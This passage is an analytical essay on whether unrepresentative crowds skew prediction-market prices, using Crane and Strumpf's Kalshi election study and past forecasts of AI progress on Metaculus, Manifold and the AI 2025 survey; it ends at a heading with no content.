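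An unrepresentative crowd causes trouble when traders' errors come from the trait that makes them unusual. Crane and Strumpf model this with own-type projection, written as the Greek letter rho. In an election the trait is political leaning. A trader with a rho of zero judges the electorate without regard to their own politics, and one with a rho of 1 imagines that the average voter is just like them. The trader then turns this picture of the electorate into a probability that a candidate will win. For small errors, averaging over all the money gives

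price error ≈ sensitivity × rho × money-weighted selection gap.

The selection gap is the difference between the dollar-weighted average of the trait among traders and its average in the reference population. Sensitivity is how much the estimated probability changes when the perceived average changes by one point.

For the AI test, the trait is the trader's prior, or hunch, about the result. Suppose the reference group's average prior is 40% and the traders' money-weighted average is 60%. The traders then read the evidence, check the rules and mostly drop their hunches, so only a tenth of the 20-point gap reaches their bids (rho is 0.1). The sensitivity is 1 because the hunch is already a probability for this question. The price is therefore 42 cents when it should be 40.

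If the traders had kept half of their hunches, the error would have been 10 points. If rho is zero, there is no error, however unusual the traders are. There is also no error if the gap is zero, even if every trader bets purely on instinct, because their instincts then average out to the reference. Critics of prediction markets usually point to the gap without examining rho, which can be measured. Crane and Strumpf found that rho was close to zero among the most active traders on Kalshi's election markets.

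The gap also has to be weighted by money. In the market imagined earlier, 950 enthusiasts staked $20 each and 50 professionals staked $5,000 each. If the enthusiasts' average prior is 60% and the professionals' is 40%, the same as the reference group's, the gap is 19 points weighted by people but only 1.4 points weighted by money. With a rho of 0.1, the price is off by about 0.14 cents.

A small bias among traders moves the price most when the result could go either way. Suppose the test has a pass mark of 80 and the best model will probably score about 80, give or take about 4 marks. Each extra mark that traders expect adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a pass. If traders, weighted by the money they bet, expect scores 5 marks too high and a tenth of that error reaches the bids, the expected score is only half a mark too high, but the price is 5 cents too high. If everyone expected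 a score of 92, the same half mark would make almost no difference.

Crane and Strumpf also consider errors other than projection, such as traders mistaking the people trading around them for the whole population. On Manifold this would matter most for questions about ordinary people, such as whether most American adults will use an AI assistant every day by some date. A user who judges by the comment section will probably guess too high.

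The formula is an approximation, and Crane and Strumpf call the money-weighted average a benchmark that real markets need not match. The formula also fits elections better than AI questions. In an election, the reference population is the electorate, whose votes decide the result, so a trader with an accurate picture of it can mostly predict the outcome. A panel of AI experts doesn't decide whether a model passes a test, and its prior may be wrong. If that panel is the reference, the 2 cents in the example measure only how far the price is from the one the experts' prior would have produced.

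## Does an unrepresentative crowd give a skewed price?

In autumn 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based forecasts did. Many critics blamed the traders. Crane and Strumpf quote a law professor who objected that Polymarket did not have "a particularly large or diverse crowd of people", and a market analyst who reasoned that Polymarket's traders did not represent the electorate, because men own more cryptocurrency than women and men favoured Trump.

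The complaint depends on an argument with four steps:

1. The traders differ from the population.
2. Their forecasts follow their own outlook.
3. This is true of the traders whose money sets the price.
4. So the price leans their way.

People make the same argument about AI, with a belief in fast progress in place of a political party.

### How the traders differ

Kalshi's election traders were mostly young men, a poor sample of voters. But a crowd can be unrepresentative in several ways, and these can skew the price in opposite directions. Men voted for Trump by 55% to 43%, so if people bet as they vote, a market where men supply nearly all the money should lean towards Trump. Most of that money also came from areas that voted heavily for Kamala Harris, which should make the market lean towards her. Critics who disliked the market's pro-Trump price pointed to the traders' sex, the trait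 that fit that price.

Crane and Strumpf also studied the 1900 election betting, when New York newspapers named people who placed large bets. They found 80 of these bettors in that year's census. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, compared with 22 for the city's males. New York's betting markets nevertheless favoured the winner in every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940. A crowd of middle-aged brokers and a crowd of men in their twenties can't both resemble the electorate, so a market doesn't need a representative crowd to be accurate.

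### Whether forecasts follow the trader's outlook

Voters often expect the candidate they like to win. In 1980, more than 80% of Jimmy Carter's supporters and more than 80% of Ronald Reagan's thought their own candidate would win, according to a survey cited in Rothschild and Sethi's *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015).

Rothschild and Sethi tested whether traders do the same, using every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange that has since closed. Of the traders who bet on Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, 87% never changed sides in up to two years of trading, and they accounted for 32% of the volume. Another 7% strongly favoured one candidate and accounted for 37% of the volume. Polls came out constantly during the campaign, so people who stayed on one side throughout must have thought the price was always wrong in the same direction.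 In a later draft, *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2015), they argue that such traders start with different beliefs and interpret the same news differently.

The 87% figure is less striking than it sounds, because more than half of Intrade's traders made fewer than ten trades, and the 12% who made only one could not have changed sides. Rothschild and Sethi also had no information about traders' politics, so they could not tell whether the opinion most traders stuck to came from the party they supported.

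Kalshi's records allowed a better test because they include each trader's home zip code. Crane and Strumpf used the 2024 vote in that zip code to estimate the trader's politics, so someone living where 80% voted for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. For each party's estimated supporters, they then calculated the share of spending that went to contracts that would pay if Republicans did well, including contracts against Harris. If people bet on the side they like, Republicans should have spent a larger share on these contracts than Democrats did.

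The table shows the results for about 193,000 people. The last column compares traders from zip codes that voted more than 75% Republican with those from zip codes that voted less than 25% Republican. Gaps are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

| Trades per person | Money on Republican side, estimated Republicans | Money on Republican side, estimated Democrats | Gap | Gap between strongly partisan areas |
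|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 24.7% | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 50.5% | 6.9 | 37.2 |
| 11 to 100 | 56.2% | 51.6% | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Over 100 | 64.0% | 64.1% | −0.2 | −2.5 |

The method understates the gap among casual traders, which it puts at about 7 points. Suppose there are only two zip codes with equal numbers of traders, one voting 60% Republican and the other 40%, and every trader bets everything on their own party. The true gap is 100 points, but the calculation gives only 4 because it counts each trader partly towards both parties. The last column avoids most of this problem and shows a gap of more than 30 points among casual traders. Casual traders' bets did follow their politics, probably more than the 7-point figure suggests.

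The people who traded only once put 73% of their money in the main presidential contracts on Harris. Partisan enthusiasm doesn't seem to fully explain this, because even the estimated Republicans among them put less than a third of their money on the Republican side. Men in this group also backed Republicans 11 points less than women did, although men were more likely to vote for Trump. Crane and Strumpf suggest that some of these people may have been drawn to the underdog, since bettors have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes with large payouts, and Harris traded near 40 cents. That would be an error many traders share for reasons other than their politics.

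### Whether the money that sets the price follows it too

Crane and Strumpf found no partisan gap among people with more than 100 trades, who produced 93% of the volume. They take this as support for the marginal-trader hypothesis, which economists proposed to explain the accuracy of the Iowa Electronic Markets. It holds that a price can be accurate even if most traders are biased, as long as a small group of active, unbiased traders sets it.

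The evidence that the gap shrinks is stronger than the evidence that it disappears. In the strongly partisan areas, the heavy traders' figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The gap also disappears only when each dollar counts equally. When each of these heavy traders counts equally, the share of money placed on the Republican side is 5.6 points higher among estimated Republicans than among estimated Democrats. That difference matters little for Kalshi's price, but it would matter on a site that gives each member one vote.

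A more serious objection is that many heavy traders may have had no opinion to measure. A trader who constantly offers to both buy and sell ends up holding whatever other people wanted to get rid of. Crane and Strumpf checked this by separating out the heavy traders who had put at least 10% of their money in the main contracts on the side they favoured less. These "two-sided" traders supplied about four-fifths of the heavy traders' money and showed no partisan gap. The remaining heavy traders, who bet almost entirely on one candidate, were still partisan, though less so than casual traders, with a gap of 4.8 points overall and about 20 points in the strongly partisan areas.

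If two-sided traders were only collecting the difference between buying and selling prices, most of the money bet on a view of the outcome came from casual traders. A rough calculation from Crane and Strumpf's tables puts one-sided betting at about $70 million among people with 100 trades or fewer, and $41 million among heavier traders. If so, Kalshi's price could have depended heavily on the people whose bets followed their politics.

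But the 10% threshold is low, so someone with 90% of their money on Trump and 10% on Harris counts as two-sided despite clearly having a view. The heavy two-sided traders put 65% of their money on the Republican side, so they were not neutral as a group, and their choice of side had no detectable link to where they lived. Crane and Strumpf's conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much of this money reflected a judgement about the election, which the trading records don't show.

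Crane and Strumpf also compare the prices people paid with how often their contracts won. Contracts bought by traders with more than 5,000 trades cost 51.8 cents on average and won 50.8% of the time, which they read as a sign of fair prices. This is weak evidence of fair prices if the traders bought both sides, because someone who buys a Trump contract at 60 cents and a Harris contract at 41 pays 50.5 cents on average and wins exactly half the time, whatever Trump's real chance was.

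Evidence also conflicts on which traders favoured Trump. In late October 2024, a Kalshi spokesman told Sherwood News (*The money is flooding in*) that larger traders leaned towards Harris and smaller bettors were behind Trump's rise. Crane and Strumpf found that the most active traders put 64% of their money on Trump. Both claims could be true, since the spokesman sorted traders by the size of their position, while Crane and Strumpf sorted them by number of trades. Also, 63% of the money in Kalshi's election markets arrived in the last five days, after he spoke.

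### Markets where rich traders count for less, or for more

If money from unbiased traders corrects the price, a market that limits how much they can bet should be more partisan. PredictIt, a small American exchange, let nobody put more than $850 into a contract. Crane and Strumpf obtained records of its 2016 market on Trump against Hillary Clinton, which include some traders' registered party. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36%.

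Crane and Strumpf describe the gap on PredictIt as several times the gap on Kalshi. They use Kalshi's diluted figures, but a fairer comparison is with its casual traders in strongly partisan areas, where the gap is more than 30 points. PredictIt's traders seem to have been no more partisan than Kalshi's casual ones, but PredictIt lacked a group of heavy traders allowed to outweigh them.

The PredictIt sample is also small. It contains 178 registered Democrats and 61 registered Republicans, and about three-quarters of the shares belonged to people with neither party on record. Its figures are in shares, while the Kalshi study's are in dollars, and counting shares exaggerates the money on the cheaper candidate. A Trump share cost 22 cents the day before the election. At that day's prices, the Republicans would have put 28% of their money on him and the Democrats 14%, a gap of 14 points.

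People who had donated to Clinton's campaign bet more heavily on Trump than other traders with similar characteristics did. Crane and Strumpf interpret these bets as insurance that would pay the donors if Trump won.

Like the cap, PredictIt's high fees and ban on automated trading kept professionals away, according to *Understanding Market Functionality and Trading Success*, which covers the site's 2016 Iowa caucus markets. Any of these rules could have made the price depend more on ordinary traders. The economist David Rothschild, quoted in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), thought the cap drew PredictIt's price closer to the average trader's view, because a very confident person could not "swoop in" and correct it. He also noted that right-wing users dominated the comments. Yet in the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt gave Trump an average chance of 53%, lower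 than the 57% to 60% on exchanges without a cap. If the traders had leaned the same way as the commenters and bet their politics, PredictIt should have given Trump the highest chance.

Removing the cap is also risky, since rich traders may be the biased ones. Rothschild and Sethi found that one Intrade account supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign. On the afternoon of election day, its owner placed such large orders that Romney's price could not fall below about 28 cents. As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange, but hardly moved on Intrade for several hours. The trader spent more than $375,000 to hold the price there for 90 minutes, then withdrew the orders around when polls closed in the last swing state. Intrade's price almost immediately jumped to match Betfair's. The trader lost nearly $7 million in all.

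Rothschild and Sethi think the trader most likely wanted Romney to look competitive, to keep up donations and turnout, though they can't rule out a sincere belief that Romney was underpriced. The price was wrong either way. Obama's price was 5 to 10 points higher at Betfair than at Intrade for months, even though traders with cash on both exchanges and an account in pounds could have profited by betting on him at Intrade and against him at Betfair.

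It's also unclear whose money set the price in the Kalshi study, which limits what the study can show. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 campaign and estimated that Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery, the process by which new information first reaches prices. Kalshi's price may therefore have largely followed theirs. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell from their data where the price came from.

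### Whether the price leaned

Kalshi's presidential and Senate prices were more accurate than every poll-based model's forecasts, but its thinly traded House district prices were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. This is reassuring about bias, but most of the evidence comes from one event, Trump's win. A market that gave Trump 60% was closer to the result than a model that gave him 50%, but it would have been further away had Harris won. The state results add little independent evidence because they tended to move together.

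Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 paper by Eric Zitzewitz, who examined returns on political contracts from 1880 to 2025 and found no sign that left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced. He could not see who the traders were, so he could not determine why from his data.

Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that the 2020 presidential markets gave irrational and biased prices despite a large pool of participants. *Prediction Markets?*, a study of $2.4 billion of trading on the 2024 election, found that 93% of PredictIt's markets did better than chance on the eve of the election, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Crane and Strumpf, however, found the capped exchange, PredictIt, less accurate than those without a cap. They scored the same contests on each exchange, while *Prediction Markets?* averaged over all active political markets,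 so an exchange that lists harder questions will score worse in that study.

The evidence against a partisan price is fairly good for a market like Kalshi's in 2024. It comes from one resolved election, with traders' politics inferred and a lot of money traded in the last month. The Intrade case shows that one rich trader can still skew the price for hours at a time.

### What people hope for and what they expect

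The election studies are mostly about whether people bet on the candidate they prefer, which economists call expressive trading. Having real money at stake discourages this. A Harris supporter who expects Harris to lose can buy Trump and collect a dollar per contract if he wins, or buy Harris for the pleasure of it and probably lose the stake. People who keep doing the latter run out of money or give up.

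Having money at stake doesn't discourage people from betting on a mistaken belief they sincerely hold. Suppose a contract on AGI by the end of 2028 costs 30 cents, and a trader is 90% sure that it will happen. The contract is worth 90 cents to this trader, so the chance of profit encourages them to buy. Under the logarithm rule for sizing bets, they would stake 86% of their money on Yes, while someone who correctly put the chance at 35% would stake only 7%. If both have the same amount of money, the mistaken trader bets twelve times as much.

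This is still only an argument, because nobody seems to have run Crane and Strumpf's test on AI contracts. The Kalshi study also counts somewhat against the argument. Many voters sincerely expect their own candidate to win, so the casual traders' partisan gap probably reflects honest mistakes as well as wishes. Both kinds of error were missing, or at least much smaller, among the heavy traders. Whatever removed the heavy traders' honest mistakes might do the same in AI markets.

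Traders have unusually good evidence about elections, though. A Republican who expects a landslide can check hundreds of polls of the people who will decide the result. No comparable poll can show when AI will match people at most mental work. A sensible trader can also set party aside, because it is separate from the question of who will win. On AGI, the belief that might skew the price is the trader's forecast itself, and a trader who ignored their view of how fast AI is moving would have very little basis for pricing AGI by 2028.

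Professional forecasters can make sincere mistakes of this kind too, even though they have reputations to protect. Crane and Strumpf cite a study in which economists affiliated with the Republican Party predicted higher growth when a Republican was president, and their forecasts were less accurate at those times.

People's hopes and expectations also differ more sharply on AI than in elections. Many people who expect AGI soon are afraid of it, so when they buy Yes they are betting against what they want, as the Harris supporter does by buying Trump. If a site full of worried people overpriced early AGI, expressive trading would be a poor explanation, and the problem would remain even if traders took money more seriously.

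### What could correct a sincere mistake

Losses can correct the price even if no trader ever changes their mind. Under the logarithm rule, a trader with belief q who trades at price p has their money multiplied by

q / p if the event happens, and (1 − q) / (1 − p) if it doesn't.

If half the money in a market belongs to people who give every AI milestone a 70% chance, and half to people who give it 30%, the price starts at 50 cents. Each Yes makes the optimists richer relative to the pessimists by a factor of 7/3, and each No does the reverse. If four of the first ten milestones happen, the optimists' share of the money falls from 50% to about 16%, and the next price is about 36 cents. This works for monthly contracts on which company has the best model. A contract on AGI by 2028 doesn't shift money this way until it settles, when its price is no longer useful as a forecast. Losers can also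 deposit more money, as Intrade's Romney buyer did.

Learning might help sooner, since new AI systems appear constantly and traders can see how good they are. But the Intrade traders saw many polls and mostly kept betting on one side. When a new model passes a hard exam, one person can become convinced that AGI is near while another notices that the model still can't run a small office for a week, and they may disagree more than before.

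The most direct check on a skewed price is traders who know more than the crowd and bet against it. On the monthly leaderboard contracts, these are dedicated hobbyists and the occasional company insider. It is harder to say who they would be on a question like AGI by 2035. Market makers, who profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, probably won't risk much on it. They supplied a lot of the money that showed no partisan lean in the Kalshi election markets, but there they could also compare their prices with polls, bookmakers and several other exchanges.

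### Thin AI markets and play money

If this argument is right, sincere errors should be most likely to persist where little money is at stake. Kalshi's 24 House district contracts, which were less accurate than a poll-based model, drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. The Senate contracts drew roughly $530,000 each and were about as accurate as the best forecasting model. The largest AI contracts have reported volumes in the millions, which puts them closer to the Senate contracts even after allowing for the way venues inflate volume. Thin trading is therefore a poor reason to distrust the monthly contracts on which AI model is best, but a better reason to distrust the many smaller AI questions. However, the House contracts ran for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf warn that this might just have been a bad week.

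The best evidence on play money comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. In each of 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose whether to buy enough Yes shares to raise the price by 5 points, buy enough No shares to lower it by 5, or do nothing. Their bets contained no information, so well-informed traders should have pushed the prices back. Prices did move part of the way back, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days.

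The bets were cheap. Manifold's automatic market maker held a stock of Yes and No shares and adjusted the price so that the product of the two amounts stayed the same. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and raising it to 55% costs about 106 mana, roughly a tenth of what each new user gets for free.

Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those where another site had a forecast of the same event. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect of a random push lasts because people treat the price as evidence and change their beliefs. If this is right, an enthusiast who pushes up the price of an AI milestone also makes later visitors a little more optimistic. Questions about unusual AI milestones may exist only on Manifold, so there is often no outside forecast to pull the price back.

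Play money may not be the main cause. When Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on Manifold's cash markets, whose tokens users could exchange one for one with dollars, the results were broadly similar. This fits the view that an incentive to be right does little unless enough people can tell the price is wrong and bother to trade. But the experiment tested random pushes by outsiders, and a skew caused by shared beliefs is probably harder to reverse. After a random push, traders who held the old view can move the price back, but if nearly everyone on a site expects fast progress, hardly anyone will think the price is too high.

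A general habit of buying Yes could also skew AI prices. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analysed 41.6 million trades and found that people systematically bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Questions about AI usually ask whether a model will do something by a certain date, so Yes means fast progress, and a crowd with no views on AI could still overprice milestones. To separate this habit from AI optimism, a researcher could look for questions worded the other way, such as whether a benchmark will remain unbeaten at the end of the year. People who like buying Yes would overprice slow progress there, while people who expect AI to move quickly would buy No.

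## Do settled AI forecasts lean the way their forecasters do?

Many questions about AI have already settled, so it is possible to check whether crowds that expect fast progress forecast too much of it.

### How to detect a lean

Suppose a crowd expects the best AI system to score 62% on some test by the end of the year, and the best system scores 82%. If the crowd underestimates results like this about as often as it overestimates them, it has no lean, even if its forecasts are poor.

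A review of Metaculus's settled AI questions, published in July 2021, found that the forecasts were bad but didn't lean towards fast or slow progress. It covered 16 questions with numerical answers that bore on how fast or how safely AI was developing. Eight came out on the fast side of the site's forecast and eight on the slow side. Metaculus members enter a range of possible answers, and the middle half of the crowd's range should contain the true answer about half the time. It did so on only two of the 16 questions. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries.

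In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found similar overconfidence among his website's readers. He asked them to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure of. On one question about how AI would place in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half can be right, whatever the result. Carlini saw overconfidence both in people who expect AGI soon and in people who think language models will never be useful.

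Yes-or-no forecasts can be tested for a lean by adding up the probabilities and comparing the total with the number of Yes answers. Ten questions at 40% each should produce about four Yes answers, so a crowd that keeps getting one or two expects too much to happen. Accuracy scores can't show the direction of the error. The Brier score, a common one, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so a 70% forecast for something that doesn't happen and a 30% forecast for something that does both score 0.49.

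### Metaculus's record up to 2023

The 2021 review also covered 41 questions on whether an AI development would happen by a given date. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. These forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would have happened about 2.5% of the time. This is the strongest sign in Metaculus's older record that its members expected AI to progress faster than it did.

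But the questions were not independent, because a slow year for AI delays many developments at once. Some developments also failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. Nobody seemed to have tried to beat one benchmark, and in another case a system met the technical target but its makers never submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. Only three questions were worded so that Yes meant slow progress, so the review can't separate optimism about AI from a general habit of expecting Yes, which Bartlett and O'Hara found among traders.

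Questions about dates can create a false lean in the other direction. They settle only when the event happens, so the late ones are still open when the early ones are counted, and the crowd's dates look too late. Seven of the 41 "when will it happen" questions had settled by 2021, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. The review therefore also looked at the five events that the crowd had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then. Only two had happened (or three, if one disputed question should have settled).

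Metaculus published an analysis of its AI forecasts in 2023, after critics claimed they were hardly better than chance. It covered 152 settled questions, 64 of them yes-or-no. On those 64, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50% (lower is better). On the 88 numerical questions, it scored 0.096 on a similar scale, compared with 0.172 for treating every answer in the range as equally likely. These scores are decent evidence that the crowd knew something about AI, but they don't show whether its errors leaned one way. Metaculus said too few questions had settled since 2021 to repeat a test for such a lean.

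Open Philanthropy (2023) tested whether forecasts leaned in one direction, using a tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had settled. For each one, its analyst found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the true answer fell. For example, if the crowd gave a 90% chance that a score would be below 70% and it came in at exactly 70%, the answer was at the 90th percentile. The answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles if the crowd is unbiased, but too many will fall near the top if it expects too little progress.

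Across all 69 questions, the answers were spread evenly because errors on different subjects cancelled out. The analyst sorted the questions by subject and found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It had perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures too. Metaculus's lack of an average lean on AI is therefore misleading about almost any single question.

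The analyst was rightly cautious about the overestimates. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the counts of papers may have followed the conference calendar. He later attributed the biggest misses on computing to a spike in chip prices, which he blamed on shortages after COVID and demand from cryptocurrency miners. He was more confident about the benchmarks, estimating an 80% chance that Metaculus really had underestimated them so far.

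AI safety experts joined Metaculus's top forecasters on an earlier set of questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, so this set is closer to the case that critics worry about. Open Philanthropy found no lean in the 34 questions that had settled. The sample is small, but the forecasters did not noticeably overestimate AI.

The analyst expected forecasters to learn from their errors on benchmark questions and raise their forecasts. Metaculus opened a question on whether its community prediction would keep underestimating benchmarks.

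### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The best recent test is a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew. After filtering, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

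According to Epoch AI, 73% of the participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. This is the survey of younger professionals mentioned earlier, in which half expected human-level AI by 2030, nine in ten expected it by 2040, and most saw a serious risk of disaster. The participants were not representative of any wider group. If expecting AGI soon makes people forecast too much progress, they should have overestimated it.

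The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the actual result. The first five rows are benchmarks. RE-Bench sets problems in machine-learning research, where an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems.

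| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
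| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

Five of the seven results were above the forecast, including two that nearly matched it. Seven coin flips would give five or more heads 23% of the time, so these results don't show that the forecasts leaned towards slow progress, and certainly not towards fast progress. The OSWorld result is the least reliable, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

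The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three happened, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI changed its rating system during the year. In May the organisers had expected to void the weapons question for that reason. (They did lose a fourth question, on persuasion, when OpenAI stopped rating it.)

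Some of the largest errors had little to do with beliefs about AI. The organisers showed respondents 35% as the best Cybench score so far, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The $4.7 billion starting figure for revenue came from OpenAI's August 2024 numbers, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the miss. The rest is because forecasters underestimated growth, as revenue grew 4.8 times.

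The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may partly have the same cause. Some respondents reasoned from the 72% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open, but o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed one. The benchmark also had errors. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a score of 88% was harder to reach than it seemed. Epoch AI had doubted that errors in the questions held scores down.

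The respondents were also fairly well calibrated on benchmarks. About a third of them gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did, compared with only 58% on revenue.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. Before OpenAI announced o3, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result. Among people who responded after OpenAI reported that o3 had scored around 24%, the median was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% combines forecasts that were far too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high. Had the survey closed in mid-December, the results would have looked like strong evidence that people who expect AGI soon underestimate AI.

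### Whether the believers in early AGI forecast differently

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, so their priors affected their forecasts (in Crane and Strumpf's terms, rho was above zero). But the two groups scored about the same on the benchmark questions, with a mean of −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the later group, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

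Both findings can be true because AI did better than forecast on some questions and worse on others. Forecasting high helped on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's members ranked 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th (Thomas Larsen) and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo) of 413. They did well on Cybench, but Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, because they expected too much progress. A colleague of theirs set the scoring method and decided how the questions settled, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

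Someone's AGI timeline is also a poor guide to the benchmark scores they expect. Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how much a high benchmark score means, so two such people can forecast the same score and still be twenty years apart on AGI.

A crowd that mostly expects AGI soon can forecast the next year's benchmarks without much skew. A respondent asked about RE-Bench could look up the current score, see how fast it had risen and extend the trend, which left little room for views about the 2030s to affect the forecast. But the survey had few sceptics. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The comparison therefore shows that expecting it in 2028 or in 2036 made little difference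 to the scores, and is only weak evidence about how sceptics would do.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked three more varied groups about the longest software task, measured in hours of expert human work, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute reports that the median expert expected the best figure to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Experts expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

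The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months but were nine years apart on when a target only about five times the current figure would be reached. If this holds generally, what a venue's crowd believes matters little for questions that settle within the year and much more for later ones. But one question put to three groups is weak evidence for a general rule, and the two answers are not strictly comparable because one is a number of hours and the other is a year.

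### The same questions on Metaculus and Manifold

AI Digest's questions for 2025 also appeared on Metaculus and Manifold with the same settlement rules. This is close to an ideal test of whether different crowds make different forecasts, but few people took part. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, an early list of the copied questions, shows three to five forecasters on each.

The table compares the survey's medians with the results from these copies, with the number of participants in brackets. On Manifold, people bet on ranges of scores, so the table gives the range that contained the median of their bets. The Manifold figures come from the cash-prize versions in early 2025, before the site dropped them.

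| Question | Survey median | Metaculus median | Manifold median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% (15) | 50–65% (14) | 40.7% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% (8) | 75–85% (7) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 79.8% (5) | – | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.01 (3) | 1.2–1.4 (4) | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 52.3% (3) | – | 72.6% |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $19.7 billion (3) | – | $30.4 billion |

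Metaculus was too low on five of the six and far too high on FrontierMath. Manifold was too high on two of its three and right on Cybench. These results are weak evidence about either site, since one more forecaster could have moved most of these numbers by several points.

The differences between the columns also reflect timing. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7% from 15 people, but the same question stood at 14% from five people on the early list. The o3 announcement probably came in between. The survey's respondents went through the same jump, so most of the gap between 40% and 65.7% may reflect when people answered, and very little may reflect what kind of person uses each site.

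Metaculus came closer than the survey on Cybench. Manifold's median was in the right range, though the cash market there had only seven traders. On RE-Bench, four people at Manifold put the most money on a range that was too high. The five forecasters at Metaculus were within about a point on SWE-bench Verified.

Manifold's traders also erred in both directions on FrontierMath. When the site closed the cash version of the question in February 2025, the price implied a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more. By late October, the play-money version, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, had 113 traders, and its price implied a 57% chance of a score below 35%. The result was 40.7%, in a range priced at 12% in February and 9% in October. Traders were too optimistic when o3 was fresh in their minds and too pessimistic after a quieter few months, so a fixed belief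 about the speed of AI doesn't explain both errors.

The October price may also reflect disagreement about which scores would count. Two traders argued at length in the comments about whether to count a 32% score that OpenAI had reported with its own setup, or only the lower scores from Epoch AI's independent tests. One thought that companies manipulate their results. The other thought the number was real and that AI Digest would accept it. People who agreed about what AI could do might therefore still have bet on different ranges. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores had hardly moved for months at a time, the Manifold market gave the correct range a 59% chance at about the same date.

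### Questions for 2026

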